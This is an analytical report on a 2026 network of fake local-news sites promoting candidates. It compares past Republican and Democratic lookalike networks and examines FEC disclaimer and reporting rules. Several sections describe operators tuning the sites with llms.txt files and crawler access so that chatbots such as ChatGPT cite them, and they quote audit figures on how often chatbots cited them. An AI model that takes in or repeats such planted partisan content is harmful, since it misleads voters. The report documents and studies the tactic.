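Financial disclosures are more promising, and Columbia Journalism Review has used them to study who paid another network. For the 37 sites, researchers could check whether the promoted candidates, or groups supporting them, paid the same vendor around 15 September. This would work only if the spender had to file a report and described the payment clearly enough. An entry for "digital consulting" would be a lead, but many campaigns buy such services, so the vendor's contract or invoices would still have to show that the money paid for these websites.

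## Who has run political websites that pose as local news before?

Both Democrats and Republicans have run websites posing as local news, although Strom presented the 2026 network as the latest case of Democrats manipulating information. The largest network run by Republicans and conservatives had far more sites than any that reporters have traced to Democrats. Reporters worked out who was behind most of these earlier sites, so the cases give some idea of what kind of organisation uses the tactic.

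### Republican and conservative sites

The National Republican Congressional Committee's roughly two dozen sites from 2014 are the simplest case, because the committee put its name on them. Time reported that the committee's independent expenditure arm, which may not coordinate with candidates' campaigns, paid for the sites. The magazine did not report the cost. The committee's spokesperson, Andrea Bozek, said the sites were legal and called them "a new and effective way to disseminate information". The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which later denied any part in the 2026 network, called the Republican sites deceptive.

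Metric Media is a much larger network. Two businessmen, Brian Timpone and Bradley Cameron, launched more than a thousand of its local news sites before the 2020 election, and it grew to nearly 1,300. Clients could pay for favourable coverage. Most of the sites carried a notice that they were published under licence from the Metric Media Foundation, a nonprofit, but such a notice doesn't reveal which political groups are paying.

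Researchers at Columbia University used campaign finance records and nonprofits' tax returns to trace payments to companies behind the network. The Tow Center's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024) lists about 25 such payments in 2021 and 2022, from four political action committees (PACs) and four nonprofits. Two PACs and a nonprofit that the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein backed paid $7.5 million of the $14 million. A PAC funded largely by the technology investor Peter Thiel paid $240,000.

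Of the $14 million, nearly $5 million came from the Metric Media Foundation itself, and only about $9 million came directly from outside groups. The outside money also paid for robocalls, text messages and research. Even so, it is far more than anyone has documented for the other networks.

One of the payments shows how someone might trace the 2026 network. Uihlein's nonprofit, Restoration of America, reported paying $4.6 million to a company named Salvo Page for "research & consulting". The Tow Center connected the company to Metric Media because Timpone was Salvo Page's authorised representative and Salvo Page shared an address with two companies in the Metric Media network. So even a vaguely described payment can be traced if the company that received it appears in other records. This can take a long time, though, because nonprofits' tax returns become public only a year or two later.

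Restoration of America now also funds its own site. The Tow Center's *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit's 'Newsroom'* (2026) describes it as part of a political operation, but the site openly calls itself the news source for the "America First movement". It does little to hide its partisanship, so it doesn't really belong with the sites that pose as local news.

One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, ran at least six websites that posed as local news in states with important Senate races. They included the Ohio Pulse, the Peach State Post in Georgia and the Alaska Navigator. One Nation has given the super PAC more than $70 million in the 2026 election cycle. Legum (2026), in *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites*, put its spending on Meta ads for the sites at $198,900 to $274,640, not including the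 cost of writing and running them.

The Alaska Navigator billed itself as "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and published flattering articles about the state's Republican senator, Dan Sullivan. The Facebook ads named One Nation as their sponsor, but on the Navigator itself the owner's name appeared only in small, faint type at the bottom. The law does not require One Nation to disclose its donors, so the public knows who ran the sites but not who funded them.

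One Nation also did worse things than hide its name. It registered the Navigator's web address on 20 March 2026, yet the site carried an article dated January. According to Legum, the source code showed that a tool for generating dummy content had added the article. One of the Facebook ads promoted a "new bill" on fentanyl that had been law since July 2025.

It is less certain who is behind the California Courier, which did not name an owner or a funder. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* reports that the Courier had spent more than $80,000 on Facebook ads since 2021, and that its articles harshly criticized the state's Democrats. Several clues point to the Lincoln Club, a conservative donor group in Orange County. One Courier writer described himself as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, which has ties to the club. The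 Courier's Facebook page also promoted the foundation's documentary about the Palisades fire an hour after the foundation did.

ISD had earlier found a handful of sites, such as the Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, that disclosed in their privacy policies that they were Lincoln Media projects. ISD did not name the California Courier in its report, and neither the club nor the foundation answered The Markup's questions. The connection is likely, but nobody has confirmed it.

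### Democratic sites

In 2022, Axios reported on a network of at least 51 sites, including the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, that covered ten states with important elections. The sites' "About Us" pages named the operator as Local Report Inc., a company formed in Florida in 2021. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* connected it to the American Independent, a progressive news outlet that the Democratic operative David Brock founded. The outlet appeared on the sites' mastheads, and six of its writers had each contributed to most or all of the sites.

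A careful reader could have found the American Independent's name, but the name does not sound partisan. The outlet's executive editor described the relationship as a "co-publishing agreement" and would not say who had editorial control. Axios gave no figure for the network's budget.

The American Independent also appeared to be behind a smaller network that year. NewsGuard's *Just in time for the midterms* describes five state news sites that launched in April 2022, published online and in print, and bought Facebook ads. After NewsGuard's review, Meta removed some of the ads for breaking its advertising rules.

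Part of the American Independent's money came from the nonprofit arm of American Bridge, the Democratic super PAC. American Bridge 21st Century was also among the three super PACs that did not reply when NPR contacted them in 2026. Its link to earlier lookalikes makes it a more natural group to ask than one with no such history. That link is only a lead, because the 2022 sites had named writers and a named publisher, and nothing public connects the group to the 37 sites.

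Both sides ran such sites again in Alaska in 2026. Novaknown, relying on a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, identifies American Independent Media as the organisation behind the Alaska Independent. That site's address was registered on 30 May, about ten weeks after One Nation registered the Navigator's. Voters following the Senate race could therefore come across partisan lookalikes from both sides, as well as the real Juneau Independent, whose name is close to the Alaska Independent's.

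### Reaching people and reaching chatbots

The operators of the earlier sites mostly tried to reach people. One Nation and the California Courier bought Facebook ads, and a Metric Media title, the Grand Canyon Times, sent printed editions to voters in Arizona. Local Report did not buy digital ads, and its articles spread because Democratic politicians and state parties shared them. Stacey Abrams, the party's candidate for governor of Georgia, promoted a Local Report story that drew on a local journalist's work. After the journalist objected, Abrams deleted the post and linked to the original.

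The builder of the 2026 network put much more effort into reaching AI systems than earlier operators did, by giving crawlers permission to read the sites and adding llms.txt files. None of the reports on the earlier lookalikes describes anything similar, which is unsurprising for 2014 or 2022. The Ballot Brief was also aimed at AI systems, but it is a voter guide rather than an imitation newspaper, and its founder is known. Werdmuller complains that reference sites built to influence chatbots get too little discussion, and notes that 42% of American adults use AI to ask questions. The Hanover Institute shows that operators outside the United States have noticed that audience too.

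The change of audience may explain why the Kalamazoo Beacon had no ordinary news alongside its stories about Sean McCann. Local Report ran its political articles alongside short pieces on sports teams and local attractions. NewsGuard found articles about Pennsylvania's best lakes on the five state sites. Metric Media filled its pages with press releases and automated stories based on public data, sometimes with little checking. One template, meant to show that Mark Zuckerberg's grants to election offices had helped Democrats, produced the headline "Democrat support in Jasper rises -3%".

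The One Nation sites copied their ordinary news from other outlets. The Peach State Post reproduced the full text of a story from 11Alive, an Atlanta station, followed by the words "Read more here".

Someone who finds sports scores on a home page will be less suspicious than someone who finds 16 articles about one politician, and this filler seems to work. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed people real local news sites alongside Metric Media's and gave some of them a tip sheet on what to check. Even those with the tip sheet did not strongly prefer the real sites. The operator of the sites ChatGPT cited may have left out such news because a chatbot that fetches one page to answer one question never browses the home page. The operator may also have lacked the time to add it before the election.

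The operator of the 2026 network also revealed less about itself than earlier operators did. The Republican committee put its name on its sites, and One Nation had to identify itself to advertise on Facebook. Metric Media's clients left financial records, and Local Report's writers signed their articles. The California Courier is the most similar case because its site did not name an owner either, but reporters could still investigate its writers and its Facebook page. In early November, reporters had only technical records for the 37 sites, and these did not identify the operator.

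### Did chatbots cite One Nation's sites?

Chatbots cited right-leaning sites posing as local news, probably including One Nation's. NewsGuard's September audit used prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown uses the Alaska Navigator to illustrate the results and names One Nation as its owner, but does not state outright that a chatbot cited the site.

The audit also provides a rough comparison between the two sides, which NPR's test could not. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the 168 answers (about 61) and right-leaning sites in 11.9% (about 20), a ratio of three to one. The difference could reflect liberal bias in the chatbots or the number of articles available to cite. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot with no political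 preference could produce the same ratio. Separating the two explanations would require a count of the articles available on each side for every question, which Novaknown does not give.

ChatGPT did worst in the audit, citing a partisan lookalike in 70.8% of its answers, while Gemini cited one in 41.7%. Gemini's clean result in NPR's test therefore seems less likely to reflect a general ability to recognise such sites. Google's earlier enforcement may explain that result, or the sites may have been too new or obscure for Gemini to pick up.

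### How common is the tactic on each side?

Conservatives have run by far the most sites, but almost entirely because of Metric Media, which has nearly 1,300, about 25 times as many as Local Report's 51. The Markup also reports that, according to researchers, most such sites lean conservative. But the number of sites is a poor measure of how many people chose the tactic, because one company can launch a thousand from a template. It also doesn't measure how much the sites publish. In the summer of 2021, Metric Media ran about 250 nearly identical stories on 220 of its sites, which probably shouldn't count for more than one busy site with original articles.

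Counting operators gives a more even picture. On the conservative side there are the Republican committee, Metric Media, One Nation and probably the Lincoln Club's foundation. On the Democratic side there are the American Independent with its partner Local Report, Star Spangled Media, and whoever built the 2026 network, if that person was a Democrat. The list includes only operators who were caught, so more careful ones may be missing. It is too short and haphazard to show which side uses the tactic more, but it does show that both have used it.

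The earlier cases are also relevant to Strom's accusation. Only the 2014 sites belonged to an official party committee. The others belonged to nonprofits, companies or media outlets that were friendly to a party but legally separate from it. This is a further reason to suspect an allied group rather than the party itself, but a weak one because there are so few cases.

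## Do federal disclaimer rules cover a website that a chatbot quotes?

Whether federal law requires a disclaimer on a website depends mainly on who operates it, and hardly at all on how misleading the site is or how often ChatGPT cites it. The law required the National Republican Congressional Committee to put a notice on the lookalike news sites it ran in 2014, and the committee disclosed in a box at the bottom of the page that it had paid for them. The law probably doesn't require a notice from several of the people who might have built the 2026 network.

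In US election law, a disclaimer is a notice that states who paid for a message and whether a candidate authorised it. Unlike an ordinary disclaimer, it accepts responsibility for the message. Congress set the basic requirement, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law and enforces it in civil cases, wrote the detailed rules.

### The test, step by step

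The federal disclaimer statute, *Publication and distribution of statements and solicitations* (52 U.S.C. § 30120), applies to a political committee that spends money on "general public political advertising", and to any person who spends money on communications "expressly advocating the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate". It also covers requests for contributions.

The FEC's version of the disclaimer rule is in *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The requirements depend first on who is speaking. Political committees, such as candidates' campaigns, party committees and super PACs, must register with the FEC and report their finances. They must also put a disclaimer on all their public communications, whatever they contain, and on every website or app they offer to the general public.

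For everybody else, the requirement depends on whether the message is a "public communication", a legal category much narrower than it sounds. If it is, the speaker needs a disclaimer only when the message contains express advocacy (words that call for the election or defeat of a named candidate) or asks for a contribution. If it isn't, the speaker doesn't need a disclaimer, whatever the message says. For example, a private citizen can write "vote for Sean McCann" on a personal website without adding one.

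The statute may require disclaimers on more communications than the rule does. Its list of media, which runs from broadcasting stations to mailings, comes after the words about soliciting contributions, while the words about express advocacy name no medium. One could therefore read the sentence as requiring a disclaimer on any express advocacy that somebody pays for, including an article on their own website. That is an inference from the grammar, and the FEC has followed the narrower reading for more than twenty years. A challenge to the FEC's reading might succeed, because since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But it would do little against this operator, because the law protects people who relied on an FEC rule in good faith.

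### How "placed for a fee" got into the rule

The FEC first dealt with websites in 1995, when a political committee called NewtWatch planned a site with publicly available information about selected officials. The FEC concluded the site was general public political advertising and needed a disclaimer. It added that view to its rules the same year, according to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022).

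The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 introduced the term "public communication". Its definition listed broadcast, cable and satellite messages, newspapers, magazines, outdoor advertising, mass mailings and telephone banks, and added "any other form of general public political advertising", but did not mention the internet. The FEC responded by excluding the internet from the definition altogether. Online, it kept the disclaimer requirement only for political committees' websites and bulk emails.

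In Shays v. FEC (2004), a federal district court rejected the blanket exclusion. The court thought some internet messages were clearly general public political advertising, and left the FEC to work out which.

The FEC decided that an online message counts only if somebody pays to put it on another person's website. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) gives two reasons. First, to reach the public through the media on Congress's list, such as television or newspapers, a speaker normally has to pay the owner each time. People who publish on their own websites don't, and the FEC compared them to someone standing on a soapbox in a public square. Second, Congress had left the internet off its list, so an online message could qualify only as "advertising". The FEC took that word to imply payment, citing two dictionaries and a survey of marketing textbooks.

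The choice was also meant to protect ordinary people. The FEC had received more than 800 comments, most of them in favor of little or no regulation. Some commenters warned that individuals would stop writing about politics online if they had to consult a lawyer first.

By the 2010s, "website" was too narrow a term to cover phones and apps, but the FEC took from 2011 to 2022 to replace it. During that time, the commissioners failed to reach the four votes needed for an opinion on small Facebook ads, and later on mobile banner ads. In 2017, 149,772 people responded to a request for public comment, and about 98% of them supported stronger disclaimer rules or some other government action.

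The FEC rule that took effect on 1 March 2023 extended disclaimer requirements beyond websites to paid messages on other people's devices, applications and advertising platforms. The FEC did not adopt a 2019 proposal to also cover communications "produced for a fee", or one commenter's suggestion that production costs should trigger a disclaimer even if the speaker then posted the content for free. Under either, a group that paid somebody to write the 2026 network's opinion articles might well have needed a disclaimer.

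### What happened to "promoted"

In 2022, the FEC considered a draft of that rule covering messages "placed or promoted for a fee" but adopted one covering only those "placed" for a fee. In a notice that December, it asked the public whether the rule should also cover messages promoted for a fee.

Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Files Comment on Federal Election Commission's Technological Modernization Rulemaking* (2023) argued that the FEC should apply its disclaimer rules to content that is promoted for a fee. The group pointed out that political committees often pay both platforms and influencers to promote content. Opponents worried that "promoted" could cover the wages of a committee's own staff. The six substantive comments split evenly on the change.

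The FEC adopted the proposal in a narrow form. *Technological Modernization* (2024) added "promoted" to the definition of a public communication from 1 March 2024 and defined the word as paying a website, device, application or advertising platform to increase a message's "circulation, prominence, or availability" there. If a super PAC posts a video for free and then pays the platform to show it to more people, the video is now a public communication. An influencer's post isn't one, even if the super PAC pays the influencer to share the same video with followers.

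The law firm Wiley Rein, in *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* (2023), reports that the vote was 6–0, although two commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, objected to leaving out paid influencers. The firm was not neutral, as it had filed a comment in the proceeding for the conservative group Citizens United. It summarises the rule a little too narrowly when it describes regulated "public communications" as paid express advocacy. The FEC declined in 2006 to add a content test to the definition, and a political committee's paid advertisement counts as a public communication whatever its content. The firm's account of what "promoted" means matches the FEC's.

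The eCFR's *Public communication*, current to August 2026, has the 2024 wording, so that wording applied when the network went online in September.

### A citation that nobody paid for

None of the accounts of NPR's report mentions a payment from the network's operator to OpenAI. If there was none, the Kalamazoo Beacon's appearance in a ChatGPT answer seems to fall outside the definition. This is an inference from the rule's text, since the FEC documents discussed here don't cover chatbot citations.

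The technology probably doesn't prevent the rules from applying. When the FEC explained in 2022 why it needed a broader definition, it listed the voice assistants Siri and Alexa among the media that had appeared since 2006. ChatGPT would easily count as an "application", but the rules still require a fee.

The operator must have paid for web addresses and perhaps for writers. But the FEC explained in 2024 that the definition does not cover a speaker whose only costs are for creating a message or promoting it through a forum the speaker controls. An operator adds an llms.txt file, admits AI crawlers and writes articles as questions and answers all on its own site.

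Paying a consultant for answer-engine optimisation is a slightly harder case, because the client is paying for prominence on somebody else's platform. But the money goes to the consultant, not the platform. The FEC left out paid influencers even though they deliver the message to an audience, which the consultant doesn't do, so it's hard to see how the consultant's fee could count.

The closest precedent is the FEC's treatment of search results. In 2006 the FEC included "directed search results" among the forms of paid advertising that the rule covered. It did not list ordinary search results, which sites get without paying the search company. An unpaid citation in a chatbot's answer is much more like an ordinary search result.

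The free articles that the operator gives OpenAI probably don't count as a "fee", which the FEC's rule requires. When the FEC consulted on the proposed rule in 2005, one commenter wanted it to cover advertising exchanged for something other than money, such as a link exchange. Two others objected that nobody could reliably value such trades, and the final wording still required a "fee". A publisher who lets a crawler in also gets no promise of a citation in return.

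The reasons behind the rule fit chatbots less well than its wording does. The FEC stressed in 2006 that people see a website only if they take steps to find and visit it. It also distinguished a speaker who builds an audience from an advertiser who buys access to an existing one. A voter who asks ChatGPT about affordability has not gone looking for the Beacon, and the site's operator reaches ChatGPT's existing audience without paying. These differences are a decent argument for changing the rule, but they do little to show that it already covers this case.

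A campaign or group could normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, but issuing one takes four votes. A Supreme Court decision on 30 June 2026 made part of the FEC's guidance, *Advertising and disclaimers*, out of date, and the FEC promised to update it once the commission "regains a quorum".

### Do the sites contain express advocacy?

The sites' content matters if someone other than a political committee pays to place it elsewhere. The FEC has two ways of recognising express advocacy. The first relies on examples. *Expressly advocating* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists phrases such as "Smith for Congress", "re-elect your Congressman" and "support the Democratic nominee". Campaign slogans also qualify if their only reasonable meaning is to urge a candidate's election or defeat.

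Under the second test in FindLaw's *Expressly advocating*, a message qualifies if a reasonable person, reading it as a whole and with limited reference to outside events such as an approaching election, could interpret it only as advocating a candidate's election or defeat. Its electoral portion must be unmistakable, and reasonable people must be unable to disagree that it encourages electing or defeating the candidate rather than some other action. CustomsMobile, which checked its copy of the regulations in February 2026, dates this text to 1995.

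The ten opinion sites very probably meet the first test. According to Bot Mutiny, their articles urged voters to support the candidate, and "support" is one of the FEC's examples. A firm conclusion would need the articles' exact words, because an article that only praises McCann's character is different from one that asks for a vote.

The "news" sites are harder to classify. The Beacon published all 16 of its stories about one candidate in the last seven weeks of a campaign, which looks like electioneering to anyone who visits the site. But the second test requires reasonable people to agree. A reader could reasonably take an article setting out McCann's affordability plan as information, so that article wouldn't meet the test. A matching opinion site probably wouldn't change that, since the FEC allows only limited use of outside facts. A single sentence asking readers to vote for McCann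 would change the result for the article that contained it.

These tests concern candidates for federal office. The articles about judges and city council members in Michigan would not be express advocacy under federal law even if they explicitly told readers how to vote, so any duty to label them could come only from state law or from the separate rule for political committees' websites.

### Why the rule for late advertisements doesn't help

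The "news" sites might seem to fit another federal category, the electioneering communication. This is a message that names a federal candidate shortly before an election, and it needs a disclaimer even if it never asks for a vote. For a House race, the eCFR's *Electioneering communication* requires that the message be distributed within 60 days before the general election and be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the district.

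The network went online 49 days before the election, so all its pre-election articles appeared within that period. If the operator had aired one of the Beacon's stories about McCann as a television commercial across McCann's district, the commercial would almost certainly have needed a disclaimer, whoever paid for it.

But the category covers only broadcast, cable and satellite communications, and the rule explicitly excludes communications over the internet. When the FEC wrote it in 2002, some commenters warned that parts of the internet might one day be used like radio or television. The FEC answered that Congress had not sought to regulate the internet in this part of the law, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2009). The FEC preferred a plain exemption to a rule for "unknown, future developments".

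The 2004 court decision forced the FEC to count some internet messages as public communications because Congress had ended its definition of that term with a catch-all phrase about other political advertising. The definition of an electioneering communication lists three technologies and has no catch-all, so the FEC probably could not extend it to websites or chatbots without a new law.

### If a super PAC ran the sites

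A super PAC is a political committee, so all of its websites that are open to the public need a disclaimer. The FEC says in its guidance that these websites need one even though they are not "public communications". The requirement applies regardless of whether the committee paid for placement, the pages contain express advocacy or a chatbot quotes them.

The duty would therefore apply to both the "news" sites and the opinion sites and, by its terms, to the Wolverine State Report. Each would have to give the super PAC's full name and its street address, telephone number or web address, and state that no candidate had authorised the site. A candidate's campaign or a party committee would also need a disclaimer, with slightly different wording.

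The notice must be clear and conspicuous, which rules out text that is hard to read or easy to overlook. A political committee would risk breaking this rule if it printed its name in small, faint type, as One Nation's name appeared on the Alaska Navigator. One Nation is a nonprofit, so the website rule may not have applied to it.

A super PAC could try to avoid the rule by having a consultant register the sites. The rule refers to websites "of political committees", and its text does not settle who owns a site then. If the super PAC ordered the sites, paid for them and approved the articles, claiming that they belonged to the consultant would look like an evasion. The FEC would probably see it that way, but this too is inference.

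The law would require a disclaimer on the Beacon's pages, but even a perfect one would have done little for someone who read only ChatGPT's answer. A chatbot usually copies the part of a page that answers the question and omits the small print. A disclaimer would have helped reporters and anyone who clicked on the link. ChatGPT might also have used it, if its developers had trained it to look for such notices.

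Neither Bot Mutiny nor Smith mentions a "paid for by" notice on any of the 37 sites. The sites probably had none, or at least none that was complete and truthful, because such a notice would have given NPR the name of whoever paid. Renée DiResta's comment that disclosing the funding would be the ethical thing to do also suggests that the operator had not disclosed it.

A missing disclaimer would be a violation if a super PAC ran the sites, but quite possibly legal if someone else did. The missing disclaimer alone doesn't establish who ran them. It is weak evidence that a super PAC did not, assuming that a registered committee has lawyers and usually follows their advice, but a committee willing to create a fake Kalamazoo newspaper might also ignore the disclaimer rule.

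### If a nonprofit hired a consultant

Neither the "news" sites nor the opinion sites would need a federal disclaimer if the consultant built them for a nonprofit that controlled them and did not have to register as a political committee. Whether a nonprofit has to register depends partly on how much it spends on elections. The FEC's *Internet final rules* (2006) require political committees to include disclaimers on their websites, but state that "Others are not required to include a disclaimer on their own web site".

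The consultant's bill doesn't change the result under the FEC's current rules, because it is a cost of creating the content. Wiley Rein thought this made the 2024 changes especially important for nonprofits, which often pay staff to produce electoral messages and then publish them for free on their own websites or on social media.

Rather strangely, the nonprofit could leave its name off the opinion sites, even though they carried open appeals to vote for a federal candidate and a paid professional may have written them. It would have had to identify itself if it had bought a banner advertisement with the same words on a real newspaper's website.

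The conclusion could be reversed if the consultant owned the 37 sites and the nonprofit paid to have articles published there, because the nonprofit would have placed a message for a fee on another person's website. This resembles the business of Metric Media, whose clients could pay for favourable coverage. The articles would be public communications, and at least the opinion articles would need disclaimers naming the nonprofit. The "news" articles would need them only if they also contained express advocacy or asked for contributions.

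The consultant might reply that the FEC's exception for paid influencers applied to it too. But the FEC based that exception on individuals speaking to people who had chosen to follow them, and websites that had existed for a few weeks were unlikely to have a following. The answer would probably depend on the contract between the two and on which account paid for the web addresses.

### If an unpaid volunteer did it

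The easiest case is a volunteer working alone, who would not need a federal disclaimer on the "news" sites or the opinion sites, because one person is not a political committee and the sites would be that person's own. The FEC intended this. When it required disclaimers on committees' websites in 2002, it reasoned that the rule's limited scope would leave a website "created and paid for by an individual" free of them.

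The FEC's rule sets no limit on the number of sites, and it doesn't require a private person to give them honest names. The FEC presumably had individual bloggers in mind, not someone who could register 36 web addresses in eight minutes and fill them with articles written by a language model. Using many sites rather than one might make the deception worse without creating any duty to disclose.

If a volunteer worked closely with a campaign and the campaign took over the sites or paid for them, they would arguably become the campaign's own websites and need its disclaimer. Copying material from McCann's campaign onto a personal site would not have that effect. In 2006, the FEC treated such republication as outside the definition of a public communication, as long as nobody paid to place it elsewhere.

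### If the operator bought an advertisement in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now carries advertising. According to Bot Mutiny, the technology site 404 Media bought advertisements there and found that advertisers could target people by conversation topic or by uploading lists of email addresses or phone numbers. A political group could in principle use these tools to reach voters in a single congressional district, if OpenAI accepted the advertisement.

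Such an advertisement would count as a public communication, because the rule covers messages placed for a fee on another person's application. This is still an inference, but a much safer one than any about unpaid citations.

A super PAC would then need a disclaimer on the advertisement, whatever it said, as well as on its websites. The nonprofit and the volunteer would need one only if the advertisement contained express advocacy or asked for a contribution. "Vote for Sean McCann" would clearly be express advocacy, but "Read about Sean McCann's affordability plan in the Kalamazoo Beacon" probably wouldn't. The second message might still be more effective because it looks like a recommendation of a newspaper.

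The price of an advertisement would not matter much. In 2005, commenters asked the FEC to exempt cheap advertisements, and one mentioned spaces that cost $10 to $25 a week. In its 2006 final rule, the FEC found no basis in the statute for a minimum price, though it reserved the right not to pursue trivial cases. So a volunteer's $20 advertisement asking people to vote for McCann would need a disclaimer, even though the same volunteer's 37 websites would not.

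Under the current disclaimer rule, an advertiser may shorten the notice if the full text would not fit or would take up more than 25% of the message. The short version must still state that somebody paid for the advertisement and give the payer's name or a familiar abbreviation. The reader must also be able to reach the full disclaimer with a single action, such as a click.

The duty would apply to the advertiser's message, not to the rest of the conversation. If ChatGPT showed a properly labelled advertisement and also cited the Beacon, the citation would still be unpaid. The result would be different if the operator paid OpenAI for higher placement among its citations, because that would be a payment for "prominence", which has been in the rule since 2024. Nothing in the accounts of NPR's report suggests that the operator bought such a service or that OpenAI offered one.

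## Would the operator have had to report the spending?

A speaker may have to report spending on a message to the FEC even if the message needs no disclaimer. The disclaimer rule doesn't cover a speaker's own website unless the speaker is a political committee, but the reporting rule has no such exception. It applies to independent expenditures, meaning spending on express advocacy not coordinated with a candidate or party. An article on the operator's own website can contain express advocacy, just as a banner advertisement can.

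The ten opinion sites therefore matter most here, because they are the part of the network that very probably contained express advocacy for federal candidates. Whether the operator had to report the spending depends on who the operator was and how much money went into the articles urging readers to vote for those candidates.

### The thresholds

People and groups that are not political committees report independent expenditures on the FEC's Form 5. They must file if they spend more than $250 on a given election in a calendar year, according to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*. They report at the end of the quarter in which they pass that amount, and again after any later quarter that year with further spending, however small.

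Anyone whose independent expenditures reach $10,000 up to and including the 20th day before an election must report them within 48 hours. After that day, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. For the 2026 midterms, the 24-hour rule applied from 15 October to the end of 1 November.

The operator would have to date the spending by when the articles were published, regardless of when it paid for them. The network's articles appeared in batches over several weeks, so the cost of a single contract could fall into several reporting periods. The operator could not stay under a threshold by paying late, because the total includes money the filer has promised under a contract, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*.

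NPR could have learned most of what it wanted to know from a completed Form 5. The eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* requires the filer's name, address, occupation and employer, the name and address of whoever received the money, and the candidate the spending supported. The filer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, whether a campaign or party was involved in the spending.

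The form is a less reliable guide to a group's donors. The rule once specified which donors a filer had to name, but a federal court struck down that clause in 2018 because it let filers name too few. An appeals court agreed in 2020. The broader statute remains in force, but a nonprofit can still argue that its donors gave for its general work and not to influence an election.

### What a cheap network would cost

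At ordinary .com prices, 37 web addresses cost up to $740 a year. If hosting all the sites until the election cost another $100, and an AI service charged $100 to write the articles (probably more than it would charge for about 600 short pieces), the whole network cost up to $940, or about $25 a site.

The FEC counts spending separately for each race. An operator who paid for everything would have spent about $25 on the site urging people to vote for McCann, a tenth of the amount that triggers a report. If the Kalamazoo Beacon also contained express advocacy, the total for both sites would have been about $51, a fifth of that amount.

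Together, the ten opinion sites would have cost $254, just above $250, so it matters whether a filer must combine spending on different races. The statute sets a yearly threshold of $250 without mentioning a particular election, which somewhat supports combining them. But the FEC's rule refers to "a given election", and under its guide to 24-hour reports, filers count spending towards the various thresholds race by race. An operator who followed those instructions would have a good defence.

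Even if hosting and AI cost ten times the assumed prices, or $2,000 in all, each opinion site would still come to about $74. An operator who hired no one could therefore have run the whole network without owing the FEC a report.

### How a consultant's fee changes the answer

Labour is the main expense. MultiState, a firm that helps clients comply with political spending laws, advises them to count production costs, staff time and consulting fees towards the total. If a consultant charged a nonprofit $30,000 for the whole network, an even split would assign about $811 to each site. The nonprofit would then exceed $250 in all ten House races and have to report its spending in each.

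The table shows how much the whole network would have to cost to trigger each kind of report, assuming the money was split evenly over 37 sites. For the 24-hour report, it counts only spending on material published from 15 October to 1 November.

| Report | Trigger in one race | Network cost if only the opinion site counts | Network cost if both of a candidate's sites count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
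| Quarterly | more than $250 | more than $9,250 | more than $4,625 |
| 24-hour | $1,000 | $37,000 | $18,500 |
| 48-hour | $10,000 | $370,000 | $185,000 |

So a fairly modest professional fee would require a quarterly report, but only a very large one would require a 48-hour report. If only the opinion sites counted, the $30,000 contract would not have required either of the quick reports, even if the consultant had published everything in the last three weeks.

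An even split is the simplest assumption, but it may not be right. Federal rules divide a shared cost according to the benefit each candidate can reasonably expect. A consultant might have put most of the work into the House races, which would raise the reportable amount. A nonprofit that wanted to report less could argue that most of the effort went into the "news" sites rather than the opinion sites. The consultant's invoices might show how the work was divided, but an outsider would not normally see them.

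### The exemption for unpaid internet activity

A volunteer may not have had to report the spending, however much the sites cost. The FEC's 2006 internet rules exempted unpaid online political activity by individuals from the definitions of both "contribution" and "expenditure". Money that is not an expenditure cannot be an independent expenditure, so the $250 reporting threshold does not apply. The FEC's *Internet communications and activity* (2006) describes the exemption as allowing individuals to engage in such activity "without restriction".

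The exemption covers more than the volunteer's time. FindLaw's *Uncompensated Internet activity by individuals that is not a contribution* includes creating and hosting a website, and using equipment and services such as software and domain names. The exemption does not limit the number of sites or their cost. A subscription to a language model would probably qualify as software or a service, although the FEC almost certainly did not have one in mind in 2006.

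At that time, a volunteer who wanted 600 articles had to write them or find other people who would. Paying freelancers would have put the exemption at risk, because it covers only uncompensated work. With AI, one person can now produce as many articles without hiring anyone, and so keep the exemption.

A volunteer who pays more than a nominal fee for a public communication loses the exemption for that payment. A volunteer's $300 advertisement in ChatGPT reading "Vote for Sean McCann" would need both a disclaimer and a report. A $20 advertisement with the same words would need a disclaimer but no report, whereas a nonprofit that pays a consultant to fill its own websites would need a report but no disclaimer.

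The exemption also covers companies wholly owned by individuals, if the companies work mainly on the internet and get most of their income from that work. This could matter if a small technology firm built the network to show potential clients what it could do, because the firm could argue that nobody had paid it for the sites. That argument would be weaker if its employees wrote the articles on company time, because the firm would have paid them for the work.

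### When a group becomes a political committee

A group that raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year to influence federal elections can become a political committee. It must then report all its income and spending, not only its independent expenditures. The $1,000 is a total for all races, so it is much easier to reach than ten separate thresholds. Including the $30,000 consultant, the ten opinion sites alone would account for about $8,100.

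Spending is only part of the test for whether a group is a political committee. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court limited the term to groups that a candidate controls or whose "major purpose" is to nominate or elect candidates. The FEC determines a group's major purpose case by case, looking at what the group says about itself and how it spends its money overall.

One $30,000 project would therefore not turn a large nonprofit that spends millions on research and lobbying into a political committee. A new group that existed only to run the network would very probably become one, although it might argue that federal elections were not its major purpose because some of its sites covered state and local races. The new group would face heavier duties than the nonprofit because it did nothing else, even if their opinion sites were identical.

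A single person cannot become a political committee, since the definition requires a group. A few friends working unpaid would not become one either. In its 2006 guidance, the FEC explains that a group of individuals can spend more than $1,000 on exempt internet activity without becoming a political committee.

### What a super PAC would have to report

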